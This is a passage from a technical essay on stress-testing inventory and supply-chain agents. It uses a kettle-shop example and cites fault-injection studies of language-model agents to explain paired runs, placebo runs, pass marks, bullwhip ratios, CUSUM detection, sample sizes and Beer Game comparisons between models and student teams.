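But the formula works badly for a stock-out. Suppose daily visits have a standard deviation of 500. On ordinary days, low orders then tend to go with low visits, with about 25 fewer visits for each missing order. If the tester forces orders to zero, the formula would put visits at 2,500, even though all 5,000 people still turn up in a real stock-out. The history shows correlations, but the tester needs to know what caused what. A shop simulator avoids the problem if the tester changes the cause, by removing the kettles from stock, and lets the simulator produce the records.

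### Deciding which shocks to run

Testers can take unusual inputs from past events. These inputs are realistic and consistent with one another because they actually occurred together. But a company has few disasters to draw on, and its engineers have probably already adjusted the software to cope with them.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults they injected on ones people had reported. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The researchers classified 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of MCP tools and injected each kind of fault in proportion to how often it appeared. Explicit error messages made up 71% of the mix. The proportions reflect bug reports rather than everyday use, and the researchers note that people mostly report faults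 that persist. As a result, 91% of the faults in the mix are permanent, which is probably harsher than real life.

Lists written by experts can include events that have never happened, such as a new import ban. However, these experts often resemble the software's designers and may overlook the same things.

Reverse stress testing starts from a bad outcome and looks for its possible causes. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) quotes the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, as telling banks in 2009 to start from an outcome such as insolvency and "ask what events could lead to such an outcome".

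Suppose the kettle shop has £20,000 in the bank. At a 40% return rate, it would lose £240 a day and run out of money in 83 days. If it ran out of stock but kept paying for adverts, it would lose £100 a day and run out of money in 200 days. But one order for 1,112 kettles would empty the account in an evening, so the tester should look for inputs that make the buyer order too much.

One misplaced zero in the sales record can lead the buyer to ruin the shop through its own response. Suppose the buyer forecasts from a seven-day average and aims to hold six days of stock. On a busy day the shop sells 130 kettles, but the sales record shows 1,300. The forecast jumps to 271 a day, the stock target rises to 1,629, and the buyer orders about 1,160 kettles for nearly £21,000. An expert listing "market shocks" might never have thought of this error.

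There are usually many scenarios that would cause ruinous losses, and some are absurdly unlikely. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) therefore looks for the most likely scenario in which the loss exceeds a chosen threshold. Adaptive stress testing applies much the same idea to a sequence of events.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software. The method searches for the most likely failure, because almost any system can fail if the tester can use very unlikely events. In a driving test, for example, an oncoming car could always swerve into your lane at the last moment.

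Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, such as a late lorry or a surge in visits, and let sₜ be the state of the whole simulation, including the system under test. Let E be the set of states that count as failure. The search looks for the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, x_T₋₁ that

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to s_T being in E.

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability (or probability density) of that disturbance in that state, and T is the step at which the run ends.

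A second learning program searches by choosing disturbances and learning over repeated runs which ones lead to failure. At each step it adds log p(xₜ | sₜ) to its score, so less probable disturbances lower the score more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total score tracks the product above. If the run ends in failure, the program gets a fixed bonus. Otherwise, it gets a penalty d, the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. For the shop, d could be the smallest number of kettles left on the shelf. Without a miss distance, a run that ended with one kettle left would score no better than a run with 500 left, and the search would have little to guide it.

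The testing program can work without access to the system's internal state. It can choose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, which determine every chance event, and replay the same seeds to reproduce a failure exactly. Lee and colleagues needed this method because they received the aviation software as a compiled program with hidden internal state.

The kettle shop is small enough to find the most likely path to failure by hand. Suppose the shop again starts with 250 kettles, and a lorry is due with 100 more each morning. Each lorry does not arrive with probability 0.05, visits double on any day with probability 0.02, and failure means running out of kettles. The most likely path to failure is three missing lorries in a row with normal visits, which has a probability of 0.05³ × 0.98³, or about 1 in 8,500. Two missing lorries with doubled visits on the second day have a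 probability of about 1 in 20,000.

This isn't very useful to someone testing the buyer, because the supplier takes five days to deliver and no order placed after the first missing lorry could have arrived in time. A better target is a failure that a competent buyer would have avoided. Lee and colleagues' differential adaptive stress testing looks for such failures by running two systems in parallel and searching for a likely path on which one fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare a new collision-avoidance system with the one it was to replace. A shop could compare its buyer with the reference policy in the same way.

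The search finds one path to failure and doesn't estimate the total chance of failure. The shop also runs out if an ordinary day falls between the missing lorries. Each such path is a little less likely than three missing lorries in a row, but there are many of them. The search also depends on the probabilities it is given. If the model doesn't include misplaced zeros, the search will never find the £21,000 order, so finding no failure doesn't prove that there is none.

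### What injection studies of agents have tested

Most fault-injection studies of language-model agents break tools or connections but do not change the market. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran 1,280 episodes on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both now old. One experiment injected faults into 15% to 20% of tool calls, one type of fault at a time. Agents completed 98.75% of episodes when the fault was a timeout, 97.5% when it was a partial reply, and 93.75% when the service refused requests because it had received too many.

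Gupta concludes that these refusals do the most harm, but chance could easily explain the difference. Each figure is based on 80 episodes, and the best and worst results were 79 and 75 successes. It is more useful to know that agents gave up after a refusal when they could have tried again, since this suggests what to fix.

AgentChaos, a software tool with 65 fault settings, corrupts the replies an agent receives from its language model. A fault can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls, or on only the first three calls. On a set of programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average drop in success rate ranged from 18 percentage points for a system called EvoMAC to 49 for MapCoder, which passes its work down a pipeline. Combined faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by as much as 86 points. Crashes did less harm than truncated replies, because the systems detected crashes and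 retried but often treated truncated replies as complete.

The developers also claim that the systems rank in the same order whichever language model they run on, and conclude that design matters more than the model. Their figures support only part of this. MapCoder loses most with all four models, but EvoMAC loses least with Claude and second most with GPT-5.2.

Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks on two sizes of the same open model, with three kinds of agent software, three seeds and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. Yet the agents finished more than 90% of runs, so counting only crashes and timeouts would have revealed little of the problem. Part of the drop was probably unavoidable, because most faults were permanent and each task relied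 on a single tool server.

How an error is presented to the agent also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with five ways of presenting the same failed call. When a temporary error appeared where tools normally put it, five of six mid-sized models retried the call at most 37% of the time, although retrying was correct. Some models did much better when the error was restated in a new message with a sentence of advice and the record of the failed call was kept. A recovery feature based on this raised success on one public benchmark by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, though some of the gain may come from the advice itself. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, which included silent corruption. Testers comparing two agents should therefore present the fault in the same form to both, or the results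 will partly reflect how it was presented.

Retrying an action can duplicate it. If the kettle agent sends an order for 159 and the reply gets lost, a second attempt may buy another 159. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted agents' actions and then replayed them, 200 times for each design of the surrounding software. Three simple designs each repeated the action 117 times. A design that gave every action a permanent identity and checked it at the receiving end never repeated one. Xu counted the repeats using a record of what had actually happened, kept separately from the agent's log. Shop tests also need a separate record, because an agent's log may list an order that the supplier never received.

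False replies also raise the question of whether the agent could have known they were false. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, a tool might report that it had changed a flight booking when it hadn't. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false reply and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and only afterwards in the other 27, so a tester who counted all 44 as "ignored the evidence" would be wrong about most of them. An agent that could have checked and didn't may still deserve criticism, but for failing to check rather than for ignoring evidence.

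These studies test whether an agent can cope with broken tools, which a shop agent needs to do. None of them changes what customers want, what a rival charges or how much a supplier can make, so they provide very little evidence of how the agent will behave when its tools work perfectly and traffic halves.

### Paired runs and placebo runs

A shocked run is hard to interpret alone because the optimiser might have done the same thing without the shock. A paired run repeats everything except the shock. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) matches faulty and fault-free runs on the same input, and Iannillo and colleagues pair their runs by task and seed.

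In the shop, the runs with and without the shock should have the same customers. To halve traffic, the shocked run can remove half of the other run's visitors and keep the rest. The difference in demand between the two runs over 14 days then has a standard deviation of 26 kettles, compared with about 45 for independent runs. Independent runs would need three times as many repeats for the same precision.

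The simulator has to attach each random number to a particular customer and day. If it takes all the numbers from a single sequence, removing one visitor shifts every later draw, and the runs with and without that visitor soon have different customers, weather and lorries.

A language model can also answer differently when given the same input twice, so two runs of an agent may diverge without any shock. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one reply by a second in ChatDev, a team of programming agents. The whole job took 48 seconds longer on average, and the median slowdown was 14 seconds. The delay may have had large knock-on effects, but some of the slowdown could be ordinary variation between runs. They don't report how much two sets of undisturbed runs differ.

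A placebo run measures the effect of the injection software itself. The tester switches on all the software but sets it to change nothing. Iannillo and colleagues did this with a "null" fault that passed each tool's reply through untouched, and they also ran the tasks with the software removed. They found no detectable difference between the two sets of runs, so the software itself wasn't causing the damage. Zhou and colleagues also send their clean runs through the same injection path.

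The tester should also check that the unusual input reached the system. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition contained no fault, in some cases because the agent had made no tool call. The drop in score is 60% with those runs included and 67% without them. Because the agent's behaviour partly determines which runs are excluded, a tester should report both figures.

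### A written test for the kettle shop

If testers set the pass mark after seeing the results, they can call almost any cut in orders either prudent or panicky. Woo and colleagues fixed their plans before collecting data, and Xu listed 44 comparisons before running the trials. AWS tells companies to write down acceptance criteria for each fault scenario. The specification below sets such criteria for a lasting drop in traffic. Its reference response, worked out earlier, is for the shop to keep its stock target at 600 for three days and then lower it to 300.

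| Item | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Shop | The simulated shop sells kettles at £30 that cost £18, with 5,000 visits and about 100 orders a day. It orders every evening, and delivery takes five days. An unsold kettle costs £1 a day to store. |
| Starting point | A simple rule runs the shop for 30 days and leaves 600 kettles on the shelf or on order. The agent takes over on day 31 with all the records. They show that half of past traffic drops ended within three days and the rest lasted for months. |
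| Shock | From the opening of day 31 to the end of day 44, half of the visitors stay away. The simulator removes the visitors themselves, so visits, orders and payments all fall. No message announces it. |
| Paired run | The same agent runs the same shop with the same random numbers and no shock. |
| Placebo run | The injection software runs from day 31 but removes nobody. |
| Repeats | There are 30 sets of random numbers with three runs each, or 90 runs in total. |
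| Arrival check | The simulator's own log must show that visits halved on day 31. |
| Predicted response | Orders to the supplier fall to about 50 a day for three days, stop for six days, then resume at about 50. The price doesn't change. |
| Pass mark for one pair | Compared with its paired run, the agent orders 100 to 200 fewer kettles on days 31–33 and 750 to 950 fewer on days 34–44. Its price stays within £1 of the paired run's. |
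| Pass mark for the test | At least 28 of the 30 pairs pass. |
| Placebo limit | In at least 28 of the 30 sets, the placebo run's orders are within 50 kettles of the paired run's on days 31–33 and within 100 on days 34–44. Otherwise the test gives no verdict. |

The pass mark uses two periods because a single total would hide an important mistake. Lowering the target at once and lowering it after three days both lead to 1,000 fewer kettles over the fortnight, but the orders stop at different times, as the next table shows.

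| What the agent does | Fewer kettles ordered, days 31–33 | Fewer kettles ordered, days 34–44 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits three days, then lowers the target to 300 | 150 | 850 | Pass |
| Lowers the target to 300 at once | 300 | 700 | Fail |
| Keeps the target at 600 | 150 | 550 | Fail |
| Orders 100 a day regardless | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Stops ordering for good | 300 | 1,100 | Fail |

These figures leave out the small reserve that a real shop would hold, but the pass bands are wide enough to cover it. The bands also allow for chance, which shifts the paired difference by about 12 kettles in the first period and 23 in the second.

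Requiring all 30 pairs to pass would be too strict, because an agent that responds wrongly one time in fifty would fail the test nearly half the time. With a pass mark of 28, that agent would pass about 98% of the time, while an agent that responds wrongly one time in five would pass about 4%.

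## How are sensible adjustment, over-reaction and neglect told apart?

Visible change after a shock is an unreliable test of a robust agent. When visits to the kettle shop halve, the right price is still £30, and when the visit counter breaks, the right response is to carry on as before. A tester who rewarded visible change would mark down a good agent in both cases and give credit to one that cut its price unnecessarily. However, an agent whose orders never change may be ignoring its records, since most lasting changes in demand alter the right order.

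"Visible" is also ambiguous, because an agent's actions can change a great deal while their results stay the same. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C by turning the heating up on cold nights, so the thermometer barely moves while the gas bill rises. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes how the pancreas similarly keeps blood glucose near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres by releasing one hormone after a meal and another when glucose runs low. Someone who measured only the glucose might conclude that the pancreas was doing nothing.

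### Actions and outcomes

A tester therefore has to record the agent's actions separately from the outcome, which in the table below is the shop's daily profit. Each combination of actions and outcome has one explanation in which the agent acted sensibly and another in which it did not.

| Actions | Profit | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Holds | A supplier fails, and the agent buys from another at the same price. | The agent saves on storage by ordering too little, and the shop runs out after the test ends. |
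| Change | Falls | Visits halve for good. The agent lowers its stock target, but there are still half as many customers. | A misplaced zero enters the sales record, and the agent orders 1,160 kettles. |
| Stay the same | Holds | The visit counter breaks. The agent checks the payments and carries on. | The visit counter breaks. The agent carries on because it ignores all its records. |
| Stay the same | Falls | A lorry is a day late, and no new order could arrive sooner. | Returns reach 40%, and the agent keeps paying for adverts. |

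The tester can classify most of these cases by comparing the agent's response with the reference response. When visits halve for good, the reference response lowers the stock target, so the agent in the second row that lowers its target has adjusted sensibly, even though profit fell. For the broken counter, the tester also needs to see how the agent responds to a real drop in traffic.

### Tolerating a shock or retuning

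Control engineers distinguish between robust and adaptive controllers. A robust controller keeps the same settings and tolerates any disturbance within the range its designer allowed for. An adaptive controller, as described in *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011), uses live data to adjust its own parameters in real time when the process it controls is unknown or changing. For example, an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its autopilot can either have fixed settings that work at every weight or recalculate them during the flight.

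A robust controller's actions still change with its inputs. When visits halve, the kettle buyer that keeps its stock target at 600 halves its orders, because it only replaces what the shop sells. An adaptive buyer also lowers the target to 300. Only a buyer that orders 100 kettles every day, whatever happens, fails to respond.

How well the fixed target works depends on the direction of the shock. If visits halve for good, the shop never runs out, but it stores 300 more kettles than it needs. Storing them costs £1 each a day, which takes half of the £600 daily margin. If visits rise by half instead, 600 kettles spread over six days support only 100 sales a day, and the shop loses 50 sales a day, worth £600. Retuning is worthwhile in both cases if the change lasts.

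Retuning has its own risks. Åström and Murray warn that feedback can make a system oscillate or even go out of control, and can let sensor errors affect its actions. Landau and colleagues recommend making the underlying controller robust before adding a method that adapts it. For a shop, this could mean keeping a reserve and capping the size of any one order to limit the harm from a bad forecast.

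A tester can find out which kind of buyer it is testing by presenting the same evening's records before and after a long shock. Suppose the records show 550 kettles on the shelf or on order, and 50 sold that day. The buyer with the fixed target orders 50 both times. The adaptive buyer orders 50 before the shock but nothing after two weeks of low traffic, because its target has fallen to 300.

### Measuring the response

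Let aₜ be the number of kettles the agent orders on day t of the shocked run, and bₜ the number it orders on the same day of the paired run without the shock. The agent's response on that day is

dₜ = aₜ − bₜ.

The tester calculates the same difference, rₜ, for the reference policy. For the lasting traffic drop, the reference policy lowers its target after three days, so rₜ is −50 for those three days, −100 for the next six days while the shop sells its surplus, and −50 after that.

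The delay to first response is the number of days until dₜ moves further from zero than it does between two runs without a shock. The buyer with the fixed target responds on the first day without detecting anything unusual, so a short delay does not show that an agent has retuned. To measure how long the agent takes to retune, the tester should look for the day when its orders fall by more than its sales did, or read the stock target directly if the agent records one.

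Two more measures come from control engineering, where testers suddenly change a system's input and watch the output move to a new level. Åström and Murray define overshoot as the percentage by which the output rises above its final value, and settling time as the time until the output stays within 2% of that value. Applied to orders, the overshoot is

(largest size of dₜ − final size of dₜ) / final size of dₜ.

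By this formula, the reference response to the traffic drop overshoots by (100 − 50)/50, or 100%, although it is exactly what the shop should do. A tester looking for over-reaction should therefore compare the agent's largest response with the reference policy's largest response. If the reference response is zero, as with a broken counter, a percentage would require dividing by zero, so the tester has to measure the excess in kettles or pounds.

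The 2% band is also too narrow for a shop. It would allow orders to vary by only one kettle around a final change of 50, but chance alone moves daily orders by about ten, so they would never count as settled. A weekly average within ten kettles of the reference response is more practical. The run must also continue long enough for the agent to settle. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) simulates a tourist town with 100 language-model agents, where the number of tourists rises 14-fold for 60 simulated hours. Each main run lasts 336 hours, which leaves about eight days after the surge to find out whether the town returns to normal.

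It is also useful to know what share of the right adjustment an agent makes. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, a set of inventory tests for language models, use the formula

q = μ + α′(q* − μ),

where q is the agent's order, μ is average demand, q* is the best order and α′ is the share. The kettle shop's average demand is 100 and its best daily stock is 114, so a buyer that stocks 107 has made half of the adjustment. A share of zero means complete neglect, a share above one means over-reaction, and a negative share means that the buyer moved the wrong way.

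### What a wrong response costs

A buyer can differ from the reference policy by many kettles at little cost, or by a few at great cost. Regret measures the difference in money. If Pₜ* is the reference policy's profit on day t and Pₜ is the agent's profit in the same shocked shop, then

regret = Σ (Pₜ* − Pₜ),

where the sum covers every day of the test. Some of this may have nothing to do with the shock. An agent that always earns £20 a day less than the reference policy would have a regret of £280 over a quiet fortnight, and the tester should subtract that amount before blaming the shock for the rest.

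A short test can miss a failure to adjust. Suppose the agent keeps its target at 600 after visits halve for good. Its regret is zero for the first nine days, because kettles that both policies ordered earlier are still arriving. A nine-day test would therefore show no problem. Regret reaches £750 by day 14 and £5,550 by day 30, and then grows by £300 a day.

Regret can also be negative. Compared with the reference policy, a buyer that lowers its target on the first day saves £900 if the drop lasts and loses £1,800 if it doesn't. If half of all drops are short, this buyer loses an average of £450 a drop, but a tester who tried only a lasting drop would rank it above the reference policy. Regret is therefore a fair measure only when averaged over shocks that are about as frequent in the test as in real life.

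A related problem arises when the standard of comparison is hindsight. Zhao and colleagues calculate the order that would have been best given the demand that actually followed, then measure how far the agent's orders were from it:

distance = √Σ(aₘ − aₘ*)²,

where aₘ is the agent's m-th order and aₘ* is the best order in hindsight. For the lasting traffic drop, someone who knew the future would order nothing for six days and then 50 a day. The reference policy orders 50 on each of the first three days, when it should have ordered nothing, and nothing on days seven to nine, when it should have ordered 50. Its distance is √(6 × 50²), or about 122 kettles. The hasty buyer has a distance of zero, despite having had no better evidence. Averaged over many random demand paths, the distance is a reasonable way to compare agents, but it can't show whether a single response was sensible.

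Zhao and colleagues also look for "demand chasing", which they measure as the correlation between an agent's order and the previous day's demand. In their version of the newsvendor problem, leftover stock is worthless and one day's demand doesn't help predict the next day's, so the right order is the same every day and the correlation should be zero. But the kettle shop keeps its unsold kettles, so a buyer with a fixed stock target correctly orders exactly what the shop sold the day before, which gives a correlation of one.

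### When orders swing more than demand

The bullwhip ratio measures whether a buyer turns small changes in demand into large changes in orders:

bullwhip ratio = variance of orders / variance of demand.

A ratio above one means the supplier faces bigger swings than the shop does. Some studies, including AIM-Bench, divide the standard deviations instead, which gives the square root of this ratio. A tester should therefore check the definition before comparing results.

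Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much of the effect comes from forecasting. Suppose a shop forecasts daily demand by averaging the last p days. Each evening it orders enough to bring its stock on the shelf and on order up to L times the forecast. Here L is the lead time plus one day, the definition given by Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. If Dₜ is demand on day t, the order on day t is

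qₜ = (1 + L/p)Dₜ₋₁ − (L/p)Dₜ₋ₚ₋₁.

The shop replaces what it sold yesterday, which accounts for the 1. Yesterday's demand also enters the average and raises the stock target by L/p of its value. At the same time the oldest day drops out of the average, which lowers the target. If demand on different days is independent, the variances of the two terms add up, and the bullwhip ratio is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

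With L = 2 and p = 5, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The kettle shop has a five-day lead time, so L is 6, and with a seven-day average its ratio is 4.2. The standard deviation is about 10 kettles for daily demand and about 20 for the shop's orders.

The formula assumes that the shop can return surplus stock free of charge, so an order can be negative. It leaves out the reserve. The same researchers show in their chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* that the formula becomes a lower bound when a shop sizes its reserve by estimating its forecast errors. Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, obtains an exact equality by assuming that the shop knows how large its forecast errors usually are. The ratio is smaller if demand on successive days is positively correlated, because a busy day is then evidence that the next will be busy too.

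The swings grow as orders pass up the supply chain. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a distributor all have L = 2 and p = 5, and each forecasts from the orders it receives. By Simchi-Levi's formula, the variance of the distributor's orders is at least 2.12³, or 9.5, times that of customer demand. If all three use the shop's forecast, the minimum falls to 6.3 times, but each firm's target still moves with every change in the forecast.

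In this model average demand never changes, so the ideal forecast wouldn't move and any ratio above one is over-reaction to noise. After a real shock, the ratio is much harder to interpret. The reference response to a lasting traffic drop includes six days without orders, a necessary swing even though demand falls only once. A low ratio doesn't prove good judgement either. A buyer that orders 100 kettles every day has a ratio of zero, but its stock level drifts, with a standard deviation of 50 kettles after 25 ordinary days. Michna similarly warns that reducing the variation in orders can increase the variation in stock and worsen service.

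### Reacting quickly or staying steady

A seven-day average gives each of the last seven days equal weight and ignores everything earlier. Exponential smoothing, another common forecasting method, moves the forecast part of the way towards each new observation:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest demand − old forecast).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose demand for kettles jumps from 100 to 200 for one day. A buyer with a weight of 0.5 raises its forecast by 50, and one with a weight of 0.1 raises it by 10. If demand instead stays at 200, the gap between forecast and demand shrinks each day to (1 − α) times its previous size. The faster buyer closes 90% of the gap in 4 days, and the slower one takes 22.

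| | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in forecast after a one-day jump of 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Days to close 90% of the gap after a lasting step | 4 | 22 |
| Standard deviation of the forecast on ordinary days | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Bullwhip ratio in the kettle shop | 19 | 2.6 |

Orders change more than forecasts, because the stock target covers six days of sales. On the evening of the jump, the buyer with a weight of 0.5 orders 500 kettles: 200 to replace those sold and 6 × 50 to meet its higher target. The slower buyer orders 260. That evening's sales data can't show whether the jump will last. If demand returns to 100 the next day, the faster buyer has ordered 300 kettles that the shop didn't need. If demand stays at 200, the slower buyer will be short of stock for weeks.

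The best weight depends on how often demand really changes. Suppose the underlying level of demand moves a little each day at random, and passing noise is added on top. Let W be the variance of the lasting daily movements divided by the variance of the noise. The weight with the smallest average squared error is then

α = (√(W² + 4W) − W)/2.

The kettle shop's noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the underlying level typically moves by one kettle a day, W is 0.01 and the best weight is about 0.1. If it typically moves by seven, W is 0.49 and the best weight is about 0.5. The same quick response can therefore be an over-reaction in one shop and correct in another.

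*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared four language models' forecasts with a fully rational benchmark in stable and unstable conditions. All four gave recent demand more weight in unstable conditions, as they should. GPT-4's weight rose from 0.164 to 0.331 and LLaMA-70B's from 0.358 to 0.709. Human participants in an earlier experiment had reacted more strongly in both conditions, with weights of 0.59 and 0.89. Across the study's single-player experiments, the models' decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's, so their weaker reactions don't mean that they neglected the change.

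### Fewer false alarms mean slower detection

Many shops have long quiet periods and an occasional large shift, so neither weight suits them. A buyer can use a low weight on ordinary days and reset its forecast when it has strong evidence of a shift, but it has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as decision rules that are stable under ordinary fluctuations but respond when a shock alters conditions.

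CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for making this decision. Suppose the buyer wants to detect a fall in average daily orders from 100 to 90. It keeps a running total S, starting at zero, and updates it every day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 95 − xₜ),

where xₜ is the number of kettles customers ordered that day. The 95 is halfway between the old average and the new one. On ordinary days the total tends to fall by five and stay near zero. After a fall to 90 it tends to rise by five a day, and the buyer raises an alarm when it passes a chosen limit.

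With a limit of 40, the buyer detects the fall after about 8 days on average, but has a false alarm about once in 336 days. A limit of 50 reduces false alarms to about one in 930 days, but increases the average delay to about 10 days. These figures assume that daily orders follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The choice of limit matters mainly for small shifts, because if orders halve, the total rises by about 45 a day and the alarm usually comes on the first or second day with either limit.

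Which limit is better depends on the costs. Suppose a false alarm leads the buyer to order 60 kettles too few, losing £720 in margin. The higher limit prevents about 0.7 false alarms a year, which saves about £500. But it also delays detection of each real fall to 90 by two days, and storing 60 surplus kettles for those days costs £120. The higher limit is better unless the shop has more than about four such falls a year. If kettles were perishable, the surplus would cost more and the lower limit might be better.

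A tester who measures only detection delay will favour agents that raise alarms too readily, since an agent that raised one every day would detect every shock at once. To measure false alarms, the tester needs many runs without a shock. If an agent raises a false alarm once in 336 days on average, a single 14-day run has only about a 4% chance of containing one. Thirty such runs total 420 days and would include about one.

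### How many repeats are enough?

Two runs of a language-model agent can diverge even without a shock, so a single pair of runs, one with the shock and one without, is weak evidence that the shock had an effect. If it had none, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction. Five pairs would then all differ in the same direction by chance 1 time in 16, and six pairs 1 time in 32. With this simple test, a tester therefore needs at least six pairs to keep the risk of a false finding below 5%, and more if some pairs disagree.

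The number rises quickly when the agent is erratic or the effect is small. Let δ be the average effect that the tester wants to detect, and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two runs of a pair. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false finding, the tester needs about

n = 8 × (s/δ)²

pairs. Halving the effect makes the test four times as long.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a four-stage supply chain. With older models, the total cost of identical runs varied by 13% to 46% of the mean. Suppose these figures are standard deviations, and a tester wants to detect a shock that raises costs by 10%. Using the same customers in both runs doesn't remove the agent's own randomness, which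 affects each run separately. So s is √2 times the figure for a single run, or about 18% for the steadiest model and 65% for the most erratic. The tester would need 27 pairs for the steadiest model and about 340 for the most erratic. With 30 pairs, the tester could reliably detect an effect on the most erratic model's costs only if it were at least about a third of the mean.

Some published tests use far fewer pairs. *CrashGym* (2026), in which agents run experiments on a simulated market crash, bases each comparison on eight pairs that share random numbers. With eight pairs, a test can reliably detect only an effect somewhat larger than s. That may be enough for a crash but not for a modest shock to a shop.

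A large number of decisions doesn't make up for a small number of runs. The study of the tourist town recorded 2.44 million agent decisions, but its main comparison has nine pairs of shocked and unshocked towns. The 100 agents in a town trade with one another, and their later decisions depend on their earlier ones, so one odd event can affect thousands of decisions in the same run. The tester should calculate one result for each pair of towns and use nine as the sample size.

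Even with enough pairs, an average can hide both over-reaction and neglect. After the three-day stock-out described earlier, the reference response is to order 159 kettles. An agent that orders 300 in half of its runs and 18 in the other half averages 159, although it over-reacts or neglects the shortage every time. CrashGym reports the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its paired differences as well as the mean, and those percentiles would reveal both errors. But with only eight pairs, the 5th percentile depends almost entirely on the lowest one or two results, so a tester who cares about rare bad responses needs many more runs than one who wants only the average.

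## What have shock tests shown about inventory and supply-chain agents?

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise, used in business schools for decades, in which one modest rise in customer demand can disrupt a whole supply chain. Researchers now run it with language models in place of students, which lets them compare how people and models respond to the same shock.

### One step in demand

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player chooses how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up. In the version Long and colleagues used, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. All the players want to keep the total cost low, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer knows what customers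 buy.

The shock is a single step in demand, as in John Sterman's 1989 study of the beer distribution game. Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks, then eight a week until the end.

The retailer needs only one unusual order to deal with this. Suppose it wants to keep 12 cases in stock, the wholesaler always delivers in full, and the retailer correctly guesses that the rise will last. In the three weeks before a new order can arrive, the retailer will sell 12 more cases than it receives. It should order 20 cases in the first week (eight to replace that week's sales and 12 to restore its stock) and eight a week from then on.

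Many players forget the beer they have already ordered. Suppose a player looks only at the stockroom and each week orders eight cases, plus any shortfall below 12 or minus any excess above it. This player keeps reordering the same missing cases until the first delivery arrives.

| Weeks since the step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
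| Customers buy | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Orders, counting beer on order | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Orders, ignoring beer on order | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 24 |

Customers changed their behaviour only once, but the forgetful player's orders climb to 20, stop for four weeks and then climb to 24. The wholesaler sees only these orders, and if it makes the same mistake, its own orders will swing even more. Long and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which the swings persisted without the usual operational causes. Croson and Donohue attributed part of the effect to players giving too little weight to orders already on the way.

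### Student teams and language models

Long and colleagues report that language-model agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams at Georgia Tech. The 80% figure compares $652, the cost for the best agent set-up over a 20-week game, with $3,207, the mean for 11 student teams. The mean is a poor summary of those teams, because five spent less than $1,100 and four spent more than $4,700. The saving is 62% compared with the median team, which spent $1,735, and only 6% compared with the best team. The researchers left out a twelfth team that spent $208,920, and including it would have raised the saving relative to the mean to 97%.

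The choice of model mattered most. Without extra help, average costs were $7,093 for GPT-4o mini, $2,142 for GPT-5 mini and $728 for the model used in the best set-up. It's unclear which model that was, because it is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in its table of 20-week costs. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

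Telling every agent what customers were buying that week also helped, cutting costs by between 7% and 38% depending on the model. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone.

### The same demand, different orders

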